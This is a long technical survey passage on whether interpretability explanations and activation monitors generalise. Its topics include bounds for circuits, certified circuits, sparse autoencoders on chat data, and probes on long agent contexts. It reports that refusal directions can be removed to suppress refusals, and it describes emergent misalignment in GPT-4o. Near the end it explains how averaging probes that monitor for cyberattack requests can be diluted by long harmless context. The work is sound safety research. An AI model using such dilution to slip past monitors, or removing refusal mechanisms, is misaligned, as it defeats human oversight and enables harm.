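None of these searches altered a prompt step by step to make the circuit fail. They drew prompts at random and kept the worst, so what they can say about rare failures depends on the number of draws. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso work this out for percentiles. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of pairs stay below. The 99th percentile of a sample will be lower than the true one about half the time, so they add a margin and read off a slightly higher value. With n independent samples, a percentile p and a margin ε, the value they read off is the one at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ when the samples are sorted from low to high, and

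P(this value is at least the true percentile) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution.

One row of their table has p = 0.99, a margin of 0.005 and a required confidence of 95%, for which 1,049 samples are enough. The estimate of the 99th percentile is the 1,044th sample in ascending order, which is the sixth largest. It is too low only if five or fewer samples come from the top 1% of the distribution, where about ten are expected, and the probability of that is about 5%. The calculation works for any shape of distribution, but it needs independent samples, and the pairs in the main test are not independent because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. For this reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count the million pairs as only 1,000 samples, which lowers the confidence at this margin to 93%.

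The bound does not limit how badly the circuit does on the remaining 1%. If a circuit fails on one pair in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,049 draws contain no failure. Detecting rarer failures takes more samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples.

More samples do not extend the bound to other kinds of prompt. The binomial calculation holds only if every new pair has the same 1% chance of falling in the top 1%, which requires the pair to come from the same distribution as the sample. No prompt in this IOI dataset has anyone giving away a book, so the bound does not cover prompts about giving away books. It also does not cover prompts that an attacker picks because the explanation fails on them.

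### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Running a network on every possible input would reveal any failure, but the computation is rarely feasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of how the network works could reduce the computation needed. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check one by one. The models' average accuracy over all of them is 99.92%.

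The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 12, 40, 7 and 31, the head attends almost entirely to 40 and raises the logit for 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

A proof in this setting has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain computation on a model's weights never returns more than the model's true accuracy, for any weights. The second is the record of running that computation on one particular model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. At one extreme, a brute-force proof runs the model on every input and doesn't use the explanation.

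The first shortcut uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. A mixture of distracting numbers can therefore do no more harm than the worst single distractor. To prove that the model is right on 12, 40, 7, 31, it is enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 31 and 7, 40, 7, 31. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number, so they can treat the two numbers separately.

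Wherever a proof leaves something out, it has to assume the worst. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation: the unexplained parts take whichever values, among those they could have, hurt accuracy most. There is then no replacement distribution to choose. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | About 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
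| Cubic, using the weighted average | About 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic, also treating the last number separately | About 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| The same without the "mean+diff trick" | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the compute that brute force does, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. With even less compute, the guarantee weakens quickly.

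Some of the looseness comes from taking the worst case of each term separately when the terms depend on the same number. Suppose one term is 10 when y = 0 and −10 when y = 1, and another is the reverse. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate worst cases gives −20. The "mean+diff trick" moves the shared variation into one of the terms before taking the worst cases, which here doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

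It works only when someone knows what the two quantities share. Much of what an explanation leaves out looks like noise, which has no structure to exploit. Gross and colleagues found that a simple approximation to the head's whole attention computation had a small error. When they instead approximated each of the matrices in this computation and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. Suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs. Their sum is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason. The problem would probably be worse in networks with many layers.

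A mistaken explanation can weaken such a proof but cannot make it false. This is an advantage over a faithfulness score, which can be high for a wrong explanation. Across the 151 models, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the explanation fitted the model's attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by other methods. A low grade is hard to interpret, though, because the explanation may be wrong or the proof may lack a short argument about noise.

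The guarantee covers every input, but it is only about average accuracy. A bound of 95.31% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000. The method also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but unavailable for most of what people ask a chatbot. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of the typical case, which would scale better but would no longer be a proof.

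### Certificates for a neighbourhood of inputs

A less ambitious aim is to prove that a circuit matches its network on every input close to a few chosen ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for image models. They define two properties, which correspond to the two halves of the reference distribution:

- Input robustness: with the replacement values fixed, the circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance δ of the network's for every image within a small distance of the chosen images.
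- Patching robustness: with the chosen images fixed, the outputs stay within δ for every set of replacement values that the network could produce on some image in a given region.

To check the first property, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and outputs both results. A verification program then computes how far the two results can differ as the image varies within the neighbourhood. Their search starts from the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the program can still prove the property, so every circuit it finds is guaranteed to be robust.

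They also ran the same search with ordinary tests on sampled inputs, and with zeros or averages as replacement values, and checked how many of the resulting circuits had the properties:

| Images | Parts in the network | Input-robust, found by sampling | Patching-robust, found with zeros | Patching-robust, found with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
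| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Most circuits that passed the sampled test for inputs therefore failed on some input within a tiny distance of the images used to find them, or the program could not rule out such a failure. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10 they had 19 filters on average instead of 16, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

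Each of these circuits was for a group of only three images, which the network had classified correctly (or nearly so, for the aircraft task). The certificate covers small changes to the pixels of those three images, not other images. The input test sets every part outside the circuit to zero, so the result still depends on that choice. Hadad and colleagues can certify both properties at once, which removes this dependence within the chosen region. They did so for single MNIST digits.

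They also prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit can never break a combined certificate. Without this guarantee, a search that removes parts one by one can stop at a needlessly large circuit. For example, if two parts cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit even though removing both would not. One of the conditions is that activations from different inputs can always occur together on some single input. This is a strong assumption for a deep network, where later activations depend on earlier ones.

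### Certified stability is not certified faithfulness

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about the search for a circuit, not about how well the circuit matches the network. The search starts from a concept dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. The aim is to find a circuit that would stay the same if a few of the photographs were different.

The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part of the network enters the certified circuit only if more than a share τ of the searches select it. The method leaves out any part on which the searches disagree too much. The guarantee then covers up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

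r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

If all r edited examples are deleted, which has probability pʳ, the edit doesn't affect the search. The share of searches that select a part can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A part whose share started above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, and solving for r gives the formula.

For images, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which protects against one edit. Their proof rules out a reversal of the majority among the searches, which is weaker than their paper's claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged. If 96% of the searches select a part, one edit could lower that share to 56%. This is still a majority but well below 95%, so a new run of the method might leave the part out.

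For GPT-2 small, the guarantee covers up to 59 edits to a dataset of only 100 prompts. This requires p = 0.99, so each search uses one prompt on average and often none. A result that doesn't depend much on which prompt is used will naturally stay the same after many edits.

Stability also says nothing about whether the circuit is right. A search that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore tested separately whether their circuits work better on shifted data. They found circuits for 100 classes of ImageNet photographs in an image classifier, ResNet-101, set everything outside the circuit to zero, and measured how often it gave the right class on other collections of images:

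| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the images used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred images (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual poses and settings (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept instead of accidents of the dataset. But they score each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. More worryingly, the certified circuits are right on 94% of ImageNet-A images and the full network on 7%, so they give different answers on at least 87%. The circuits therefore explain very poorly what the network does with these photographs, including its mistakes. The IOI circuit had the same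 problem on prompts that repeat both names.

The language results are less extreme. On the hardest set of shifted IOI prompts, the full model is right 79% of the time, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified one 91%. The set has only 100 prompts, so the certified circuit gets about six more right than the ordinary one. Anani and colleagues tried several values of τ and p and reported the best for each test set, which favours their method somewhat.

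Other findings support the narrower claim that certification removes unreliable parts. On most of the shifted image sets, rediscovered certified circuits overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did. Certified circuits also beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 searches, so the gain does not come from averaging alone. But in a third image model, a vision transformer, certified circuits were at most about two percentage points better than ordinary ones.

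### Certificates for billion-parameter models

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies the word "certificate" to much larger language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). For each layer, BlockCert builds a substitute and records how closely it reproduces the original layer's output on a set of prompts. It stores these measurements with digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone can repeat and confirm the calculation.

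The substitutes copy the original weights and don't simplify or explain anything, so the only differences are numerical ones between two implementations. One of the GPT-2 experiments used two prompts. Andric says that the certificates are repeatable summaries of measurements on particular prompts and do not cover future inputs.

BlockCert also includes a computer-checked theorem on how errors in the layers add up. If layer i of the substitute always differs from the original by at most εᵢ, and layer j can enlarge a difference between two inputs by at most a factor Lⱼ, then the final outputs differ by at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the Lⱼ of every later layer. The theorem requires the limits εᵢ to hold for every input, but BlockCert measures them on a sample. The multipliers can also make the bound very large. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, an error in the first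 could grow more than 500,000-fold. Gross and colleagues met the same worst-case problem within a single attention head.

### Samples, certificates and proofs

Suppose a circuit agrees with its network on every input except one, where it gives a completely different answer. A random sample will almost certainly miss that input, and the percentile bound will still be correct, because it allows for a small share of failures of any size. A certificate for a neighbourhood rules out such a failure inside the neighbourhood but not outside it. A proof over all inputs has to account for the exception, but may still allow it. Here it would be impossible to prove that the circuit and network never differ by more than δ, but possible to prove that they agree on at least 95% of inputs.

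| | Inputs covered | What it leaves open | Largest network above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled percentile | New draws from the same distribution | The size of the failures beyond the percentile | GPT-2 small |
| Neighbourhood certificate | Every input close to the chosen ones | Everything further away | An image model with 72 filters |
| Proof of average accuracy | Every possible input | Which inputs fail, up to the permitted share | One layer with one attention head |

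Neighbourhoods also suit images better than text. A slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, and someone trying to fool an image classifier may well make changes that small. The smallest possible change to a prompt is replacing a whole token, which can reverse the prompt's meaning. A certificate for small numerical changes to a model's internal representation of one prompt would probably not cover any other prompt a person could type.

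For language models, therefore, all the evidence above that a circuit matches the full model comes from samples. Whether that evidence applies to the model in use depends on how closely the samples resemble the inputs users send.

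## Explanations built on pretraining text, tested on chat

A circuit is made up of parts that a network already has, such as attention heads. Many explanations of larger language models instead use features, which researchers extract from the network's activations by training a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The features depend on the text used to train the SAE, so the explanation depends on this choice of inputs too. This text has mostly been web pages and similar documents, whereas people mostly use language models by chatting with them.

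### Training and scoring a dictionary

An SAE contains a dictionary, which is a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … in the space of activations. Given an activation x, the SAE computes a strength fᵢ for every entry in the dictionary, sets low strengths to zero and adds up the rest:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. In a common version, training minimises the average of

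|x − x̂|² + λ · (number of active entries)

over the activations that the language model produces on the training text. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Researchers work out afterwards what each entry stands for, mostly by reading the passages on which it is most active.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 dictionaries of this kind for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few researchers have the computing power to train their own set, and training a new one for every updated version of a model is unattractive even for a large company.

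Researchers score a dictionary in two main ways. The fraction of variance unexplained measures how well it reconstructs activations:

average of |x − x̂|² / average of |x − x̄|²

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. The second score is the added loss. Researchers substitute x̂ for x while the language model runs, and measure how much its loss on the next token rises. An added loss of 0.1 means that the probability the model gives to the right token falls by about 10% on a typical token (in the sense of a geometric mean).

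Many studies report the percentage of loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing, but define 0% as the loss under zero ablation. Zeroing a whole layer's residual stream ruins a language model's predictions, so most dictionaries look good by comparison. In one example below, the model's loss is 1.70 normally, 1.80 with the reconstruction and 10.37 with zeros, so the dictionary recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.9%. If the reconstruction had added three times as much loss, the dictionary would still have recovered 96.5%.

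Companies train a base model to predict ordinary text, then train it further on conversations to make a chat model. Someone who applies the base model's dictionary to the chat model's activations on a conversation therefore changes both the network and the kind of text. Studies of whether dictionaries "transfer" to chat models often change only one of these.

### Changing the model

The first evidence came from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one dictionary for the base version of Mistral-7B and another for the chat version, both using text from the Pile. On Pile text, the base dictionary added 0.10 to the chat model's loss, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own dictionary. Transfer was worse in the other direction, with the chat dictionary adding 0.28 to the base model's loss, compared with 0.12 for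 the base model's own dictionary.

These figures exclude activations with unusually large values, which make up about 0.2% of activations in the chat model and occur mostly at the start of a text and at line breaks. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the base dictionary's average squared error on the chat model rose more than 500-fold, but its added loss rose only from 0.10 to 0.14. They fixed most of the problem by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. The extra training also used the Pile, so it adapted the dictionary to the new model but not to conversations.

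Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also reports a marked decline on that model but reasonable results on Mistral-7B. It found signs that some individual features still transferred in Gemma, even though the dictionary as a whole did not transfer well.

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports results for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The added loss was 0.8631 on the base model and 0.8860 on the chat model, and the paper concludes that the dictionary transfers. But both figures come from OpenWebText, so they don't show how well the dictionary works on chats. The losses are also high enough to cut the typical probability of the right token by more than half, so the dictionary loses a lot of information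 in both models.

### Changing the inputs

Kissane and colleagues also tested their two Mistral dictionaries on replies that the chat model wrote to about 50 instructions. Together with the results on the Pile, this gives a rough way to compare the two changes. All the figures are for the chat model, again without the unusually large activations:

| Model whose activations trained the dictionary | Added loss on web text | Added loss on chat replies | Variance explained on web text | Variance explained on chat replies |
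|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.33 | 60.9% | 49.7% |
| Chat | 0.08 | 0.30 | 69.2% | 54.4% |

Using the base model's dictionary instead of the chat model's raises the added loss by 0.02 or 0.03, while moving from web text to chat replies raises it by 0.22 or 0.23. The comparison is not exact, because the replies are much more predictable than web text (the model's normal loss is 0.16 on the replies and 1.70 on web text) and 50 instructions is a small sample. Still, both dictionaries do clearly worse on chats, and a researcher who only compared them with each other would not notice.

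For its main chat result, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al.) tested dictionaries on 1,024 replies that the chat version of Gemma 2 9B wrote to prompts Google had used to train another chat model. Dictionaries from the base model increased the loss on these replies almost as little as dictionaries from the chat model did. But both sets were trained on the same pretraining documents. For the chat model's dictionaries, each document had the markers for a user's message put before it and the markers for a reply after it. The result is good evidence that using the base model's dictionaries on the chat model does little harm, but it can't show how much better a dictionary trained on real conversations would be.

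The two kinds of dictionary differed more in variance explained than in loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. A dictionary without those new features would reconstruct activations less accurately without raising the loss much. The missing features could still be important for safety, since a feature can be important for safety without affecting many tokens.

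The added loss is of little use as a measure on user messages. Chat training teaches a model to write replies, not to predict what users will type, so a less accurate activation can improve its predictions of user text. On user messages, the Mistral chat dictionary lowered the loss by 0.08 and so "recovered" 100.9% of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues also saw the loss fall in some cases. This is a problem for safety work because harmful requests appear in user messages.

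Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did train dictionaries on chats. They took the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for five layers of Gemma 2 2B and trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They then tested the original and adapted dictionaries on the chat model's replies to instructions. The ordinary loss was 0.299:

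| Layer | Added loss, original | Added loss, adapted | Loss recovered, original | Loss recovered, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 99% | 100% |
| 13 | 0.165 | 0.036 | 98% | 100% |
| 14 | 0.179 | 0.029 | 98% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.146 | 0.022 | 98% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.128 | 0.028 | 99% | 100% |

The original dictionaries add four to seven times as much loss as the adapted ones, although the percentages make adaptation look unimportant. Part of the improvement could come from the extra training in general, or from adapting to the chat model. The results on the Pile give an idea of how large that part is. Adaptation reduced the added loss on the Pile by about 26% on average over the five layers, compared with about 80% on replies. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to chats.

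Yeo and colleagues judged the difference unimportant for their purposes, because they look for features in the user's message, where the two kinds of dictionary have similar losses. That argument is weak, because the loss on user messages is so uninformative. On harmful requests, the original dictionary for layer 15 "recovered" 110%.

Results also vary across kinds of text other than chat. Among several kinds of text in the Pile, the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues attributed the poor result on the proceedings to the training text, which was mostly English.

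### A direction for refusal

Average scores don't show which concepts a dictionary has captured. To find out, researchers can search the dictionary for something they already know the model represents. One example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. It is the difference between a chat model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions and its average activation at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations makes it much less likely to refuse.

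*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up from the group behind the Mistral study, used this direction to compare two dictionaries for the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. One dictionary learned from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Everything else was the same, including the model, the layer, the 32,768 entries, the 400 million training tokens and the chat markers around each text. These are their ordinary scores:

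| Training text | Test text | Active entries per token | Added loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 0.390 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 0.502 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

As expected, each dictionary does better on the kind of text it was built on. On chats, the Pile dictionary does somewhat worse and uses more entries, but nothing in its row suggests that it lacks anything important.

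The group then passed the harmful and harmless activations through each dictionary and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The direction recomputed from the chat dictionary was much closer to the original. The group also approximated the original direction with a few dictionary entries, fitting the weights for the closest match. One entry from the chat dictionary came closer than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary.

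The entries that contributed most also differed in meaning. In the chat dictionary, the top two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile dictionary, the top entry was often active at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile entry closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". This concept makes sense for a dictionary trained on web pages, which often mention bombs but rarely contain requests for an assistant to help build one. A monitor based on this entry would probably flag a history student's question about terrorism as well as a request for help with an attack.

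As a last test, the group removed the direction of one dictionary entry at a time from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction of the chat dictionary's best entry suppressed refusals more than removing that of the Pile dictionary's best entry, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

Two more dictionaries, trained on the base version of Qwen, help separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the inputs. A dictionary trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this direction. In the rough comparison for Mistral, changing the inputs also worsened the results more than changing the model did.

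The study covers one small model with one dictionary per dataset, and the group warns that the results may not carry over to larger models or newer types of SAE. Yeo and colleagues found a smaller gap in Gemma 2 2B. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed refusal directions, which is 1 when the two point the same way, was 0.86 for the web-text dictionary, *Gemma Scope*, and 0.98 for the one adapted to chats. This means that 26% (1 − 0.86²) of the first reconstruction's squared length is perpendicular to the original direction, compared with 4% for the second.

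A single refusal direction is an incomplete test of a dictionary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined several kinds of refusal and found that their directions differ, so a dictionary could reconstruct one well and another badly. The paper also found that pushing the model along any of these directions increases refusals by a similar amount, which suggests that the differences may matter less for controlling refusals than for explaining them.

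### How an average hides a missing feature

Both training and scoring give little weight to rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on a share q of the training tokens, and an entry for it would reduce the squared error by s each time, after subtracting the penalty λ. The entry would then lower the average loss by q · s. A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, so training tends to use them for the concepts that lower the average loss most. A concept that lowers the loss ten times as much per use but is a thousand times rarer has only a hundredth of the effect on the average. This calculation treats concepts as independent, which is too simple, but it fits a finding by Templeton and colleagues, cited in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, that a concept's frequency in the training data strongly affects whether a dictionary represents it. They also found that rarer concepts need larger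 dictionaries.

The scores have the same weakness. Suppose one chat token in 10,000 comes at the end of a harmful request, and the refusal signal accounts for 30% of the variance there. If a dictionary misses the signal completely, the fraction of variance unexplained rises by 0.3 / 10,000, or 0.00003. That change would be too small to notice, since the Qwen chat dictionary left 0.188 of the variance unexplained.

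The added loss can be small even when the model's behaviour reverses. Suppose a model has a 95% probability of starting its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), and substituting the reconstruction lowers this to 5%. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9. Averaged over a reply of 256 tokens, the increase is 0.011. If only one reply in 100 is a refusal, the average over all replies increases by about 0.0001, far less than the 0.022 that even the best adapted dictionary in the table for Gemma adds.

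These tests also measure the loss on replies that the unmodified model has already written. Even if the reconstruction has removed the refusal signal, the words "I can't help with" are still in the model's context, and it can easily predict a continuation in the same tone. In actual use, it might have started with "Here are the steps" instead. A more direct test would substitute the reconstruction while the model writes its own replies to harmful requests, and count how many it refuses. This would detect a missing refusal feature even if the average loss hardly changed, but someone has to decide in advance to test refusal.

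### Features that do carry over

A dictionary that misses some features can still contain useful ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment. When they trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Because they expected the features behind this behaviour to form during pretraining, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million entries on the base model with pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with the chat model.

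They compared each entry's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 entries whose activity had increased the most. Then they added each entry's direction to the model's activations to see whether it caused malicious answers. Ten entries had a strong effect, and the strongest appeared to represent a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained models behave better.

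On web pages, the same entry was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the houses they had shot at. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, it was most active on offensive content and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The two lists are recognizably related, but few people would have predicted the second from the first.

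The result is strong evidence that a dictionary trained on web text can contain a feature that controls a chat model's behaviour. The search could only find features that had an entry, so it does not show that the dictionary is complete. The team also trained models on real human-written data, and some of these gave answers that the automatic grader labelled misaligned, although the toxic persona entry was not very active in them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues think this is a different effect, linked to incoherent writing, so low activity in the entry does not rule out bad answers from other causes.

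Farrell and colleagues found a similar result with a feature for evolution and natural selection, from a dictionary trained on OpenWebText. The feature's highest activity was 2.6 in a sample of web text and 10.9 in an equally large sample of questions about dangerous biology. The label still fitted, but the peak was about four times as high. An alarm threshold chosen from web text could therefore be far from right for specialised questions.

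Transfer is less reliable in detection tasks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used *Gemma Scope*-style dictionaries for Gemma 2 to detect whether the model recognises that a question can be answered. They compared individual features with probes, small classifiers trained directly on the activations. Probes did better than features on the kinds of question the probes had been trained on, and features transferred inconsistently to other kinds. A feature labelled with a general concept may therefore detect it only in some contexts.

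A dictionary for a base model also can't have a proper entry for a concept that the model acquires only in chat training. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) look for such concepts with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models together, so that each entry has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. An entry whose base-model direction has almost zero length might represent a concept that is new in the chat model, but it might also be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, which discourages active entries. Counting such entries is therefore not a reliable measure of what chat training added.

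### Training dictionaries on chats

Google DeepMind changed its method for the next generation of dictionaries. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the chat models, they started from the base models' dictionaries and trained them further on the corresponding Gemma model's replies to users' prompts from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. This covers both changes, since the activations come from the chat model and the text consists of chats.

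McDougall and colleagues justify starting from the base dictionaries partly by the earlier evidence that most entries survive chat training. This use of the evidence is sound, because the old entries only need to be a good starting point. For a few dictionaries, they also added a term to the training objective that penalises the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction. This favours features that affect what the model predicts next. The term is still averaged over the training text, so it gives little weight to a feature that matters in one conversation in 10,000.

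Harmful requests are more common in chat datasets such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant than on web pages, but any particular kind may still be very rare, and newer kinds will be missing because both datasets date from 2023. Developers can add examples of a particular danger. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites reports by Bricken and colleagues that adding synthetic text about biological weapons to a dictionary's training data gave it more features on that subject and improved classifiers built on them. Developers need to know which danger to include, just as causal scrubbing can expose a false explanation only with inputs on which the true and the supposed feature disagree.

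## Explanations and monitors on long contexts, many turns and agents

Even dictionaries trained on chats are usually trained on only short pieces of text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. GPT-4 processed this text in pieces of 64 tokens, or a few sentences, so no activation reflected more context than that. They also scored the dictionary on pieces of this length. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2025 to find the toxic persona feature had a context length of 1,024 tokens.

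Agents work with much longer inputs. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. A program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the average context grew to between 69,000 and 80,000 tokens, depending on the model and its settings. That is over 1,000 times as long as the pieces of text used to build the GPT-4 dictionary and about 70 times as long as those used for the persona dictionary. Across five benchmarks, most combinations of model and task averaged 12 to 62 turns.

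An agent's context also differs in content, because it contains files, command output, error messages, and the model's own earlier reasoning and tool calls. A mistake can therefore affect everything the model reads afterwards. On a data analytics benchmark, Gemma without its reasoning mode attempted 2,757 file edits, of which 95.4% failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. Such an agent routinely reads long records of its own failed edits, which must be very rare on web pages and in chat collections.

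### How a probe pools its scores

The most detailed evidence on long inputs comes from probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cost very little to run because the model already computes these activations, whereas having a second language model check every request could double the cost.

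The model produces one activation per token, so a probe has to combine many token scores into one. The simplest design takes the average:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j and w is a list of learned weights. As an invented example, suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any input that averages above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is (100 − 80) / 100, or 0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same request sits among 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost −1, about the same as for harmless code, so the probe doesn't flag it.

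An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns which ones to weight more heavily. It takes a longer prompt to dilute the harmful tokens, but they can still be diluted. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the harmful tokens make up 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 2% in one of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced averages with maxima. Their MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which scores every token and keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds these up. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If one stretch of harmless code in a million scores above the threshold, an input with 900,000 independent stretches has a 59% chance of setting off the probe. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise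 that takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then uses the highest average, so a single odd token is less likely to raise an alarm.

### Which inputs the Gemini study used

The study separates the inputs used to train the probes, those used to choose thresholds and random starting weights (validation), and those used to measure errors:

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
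|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
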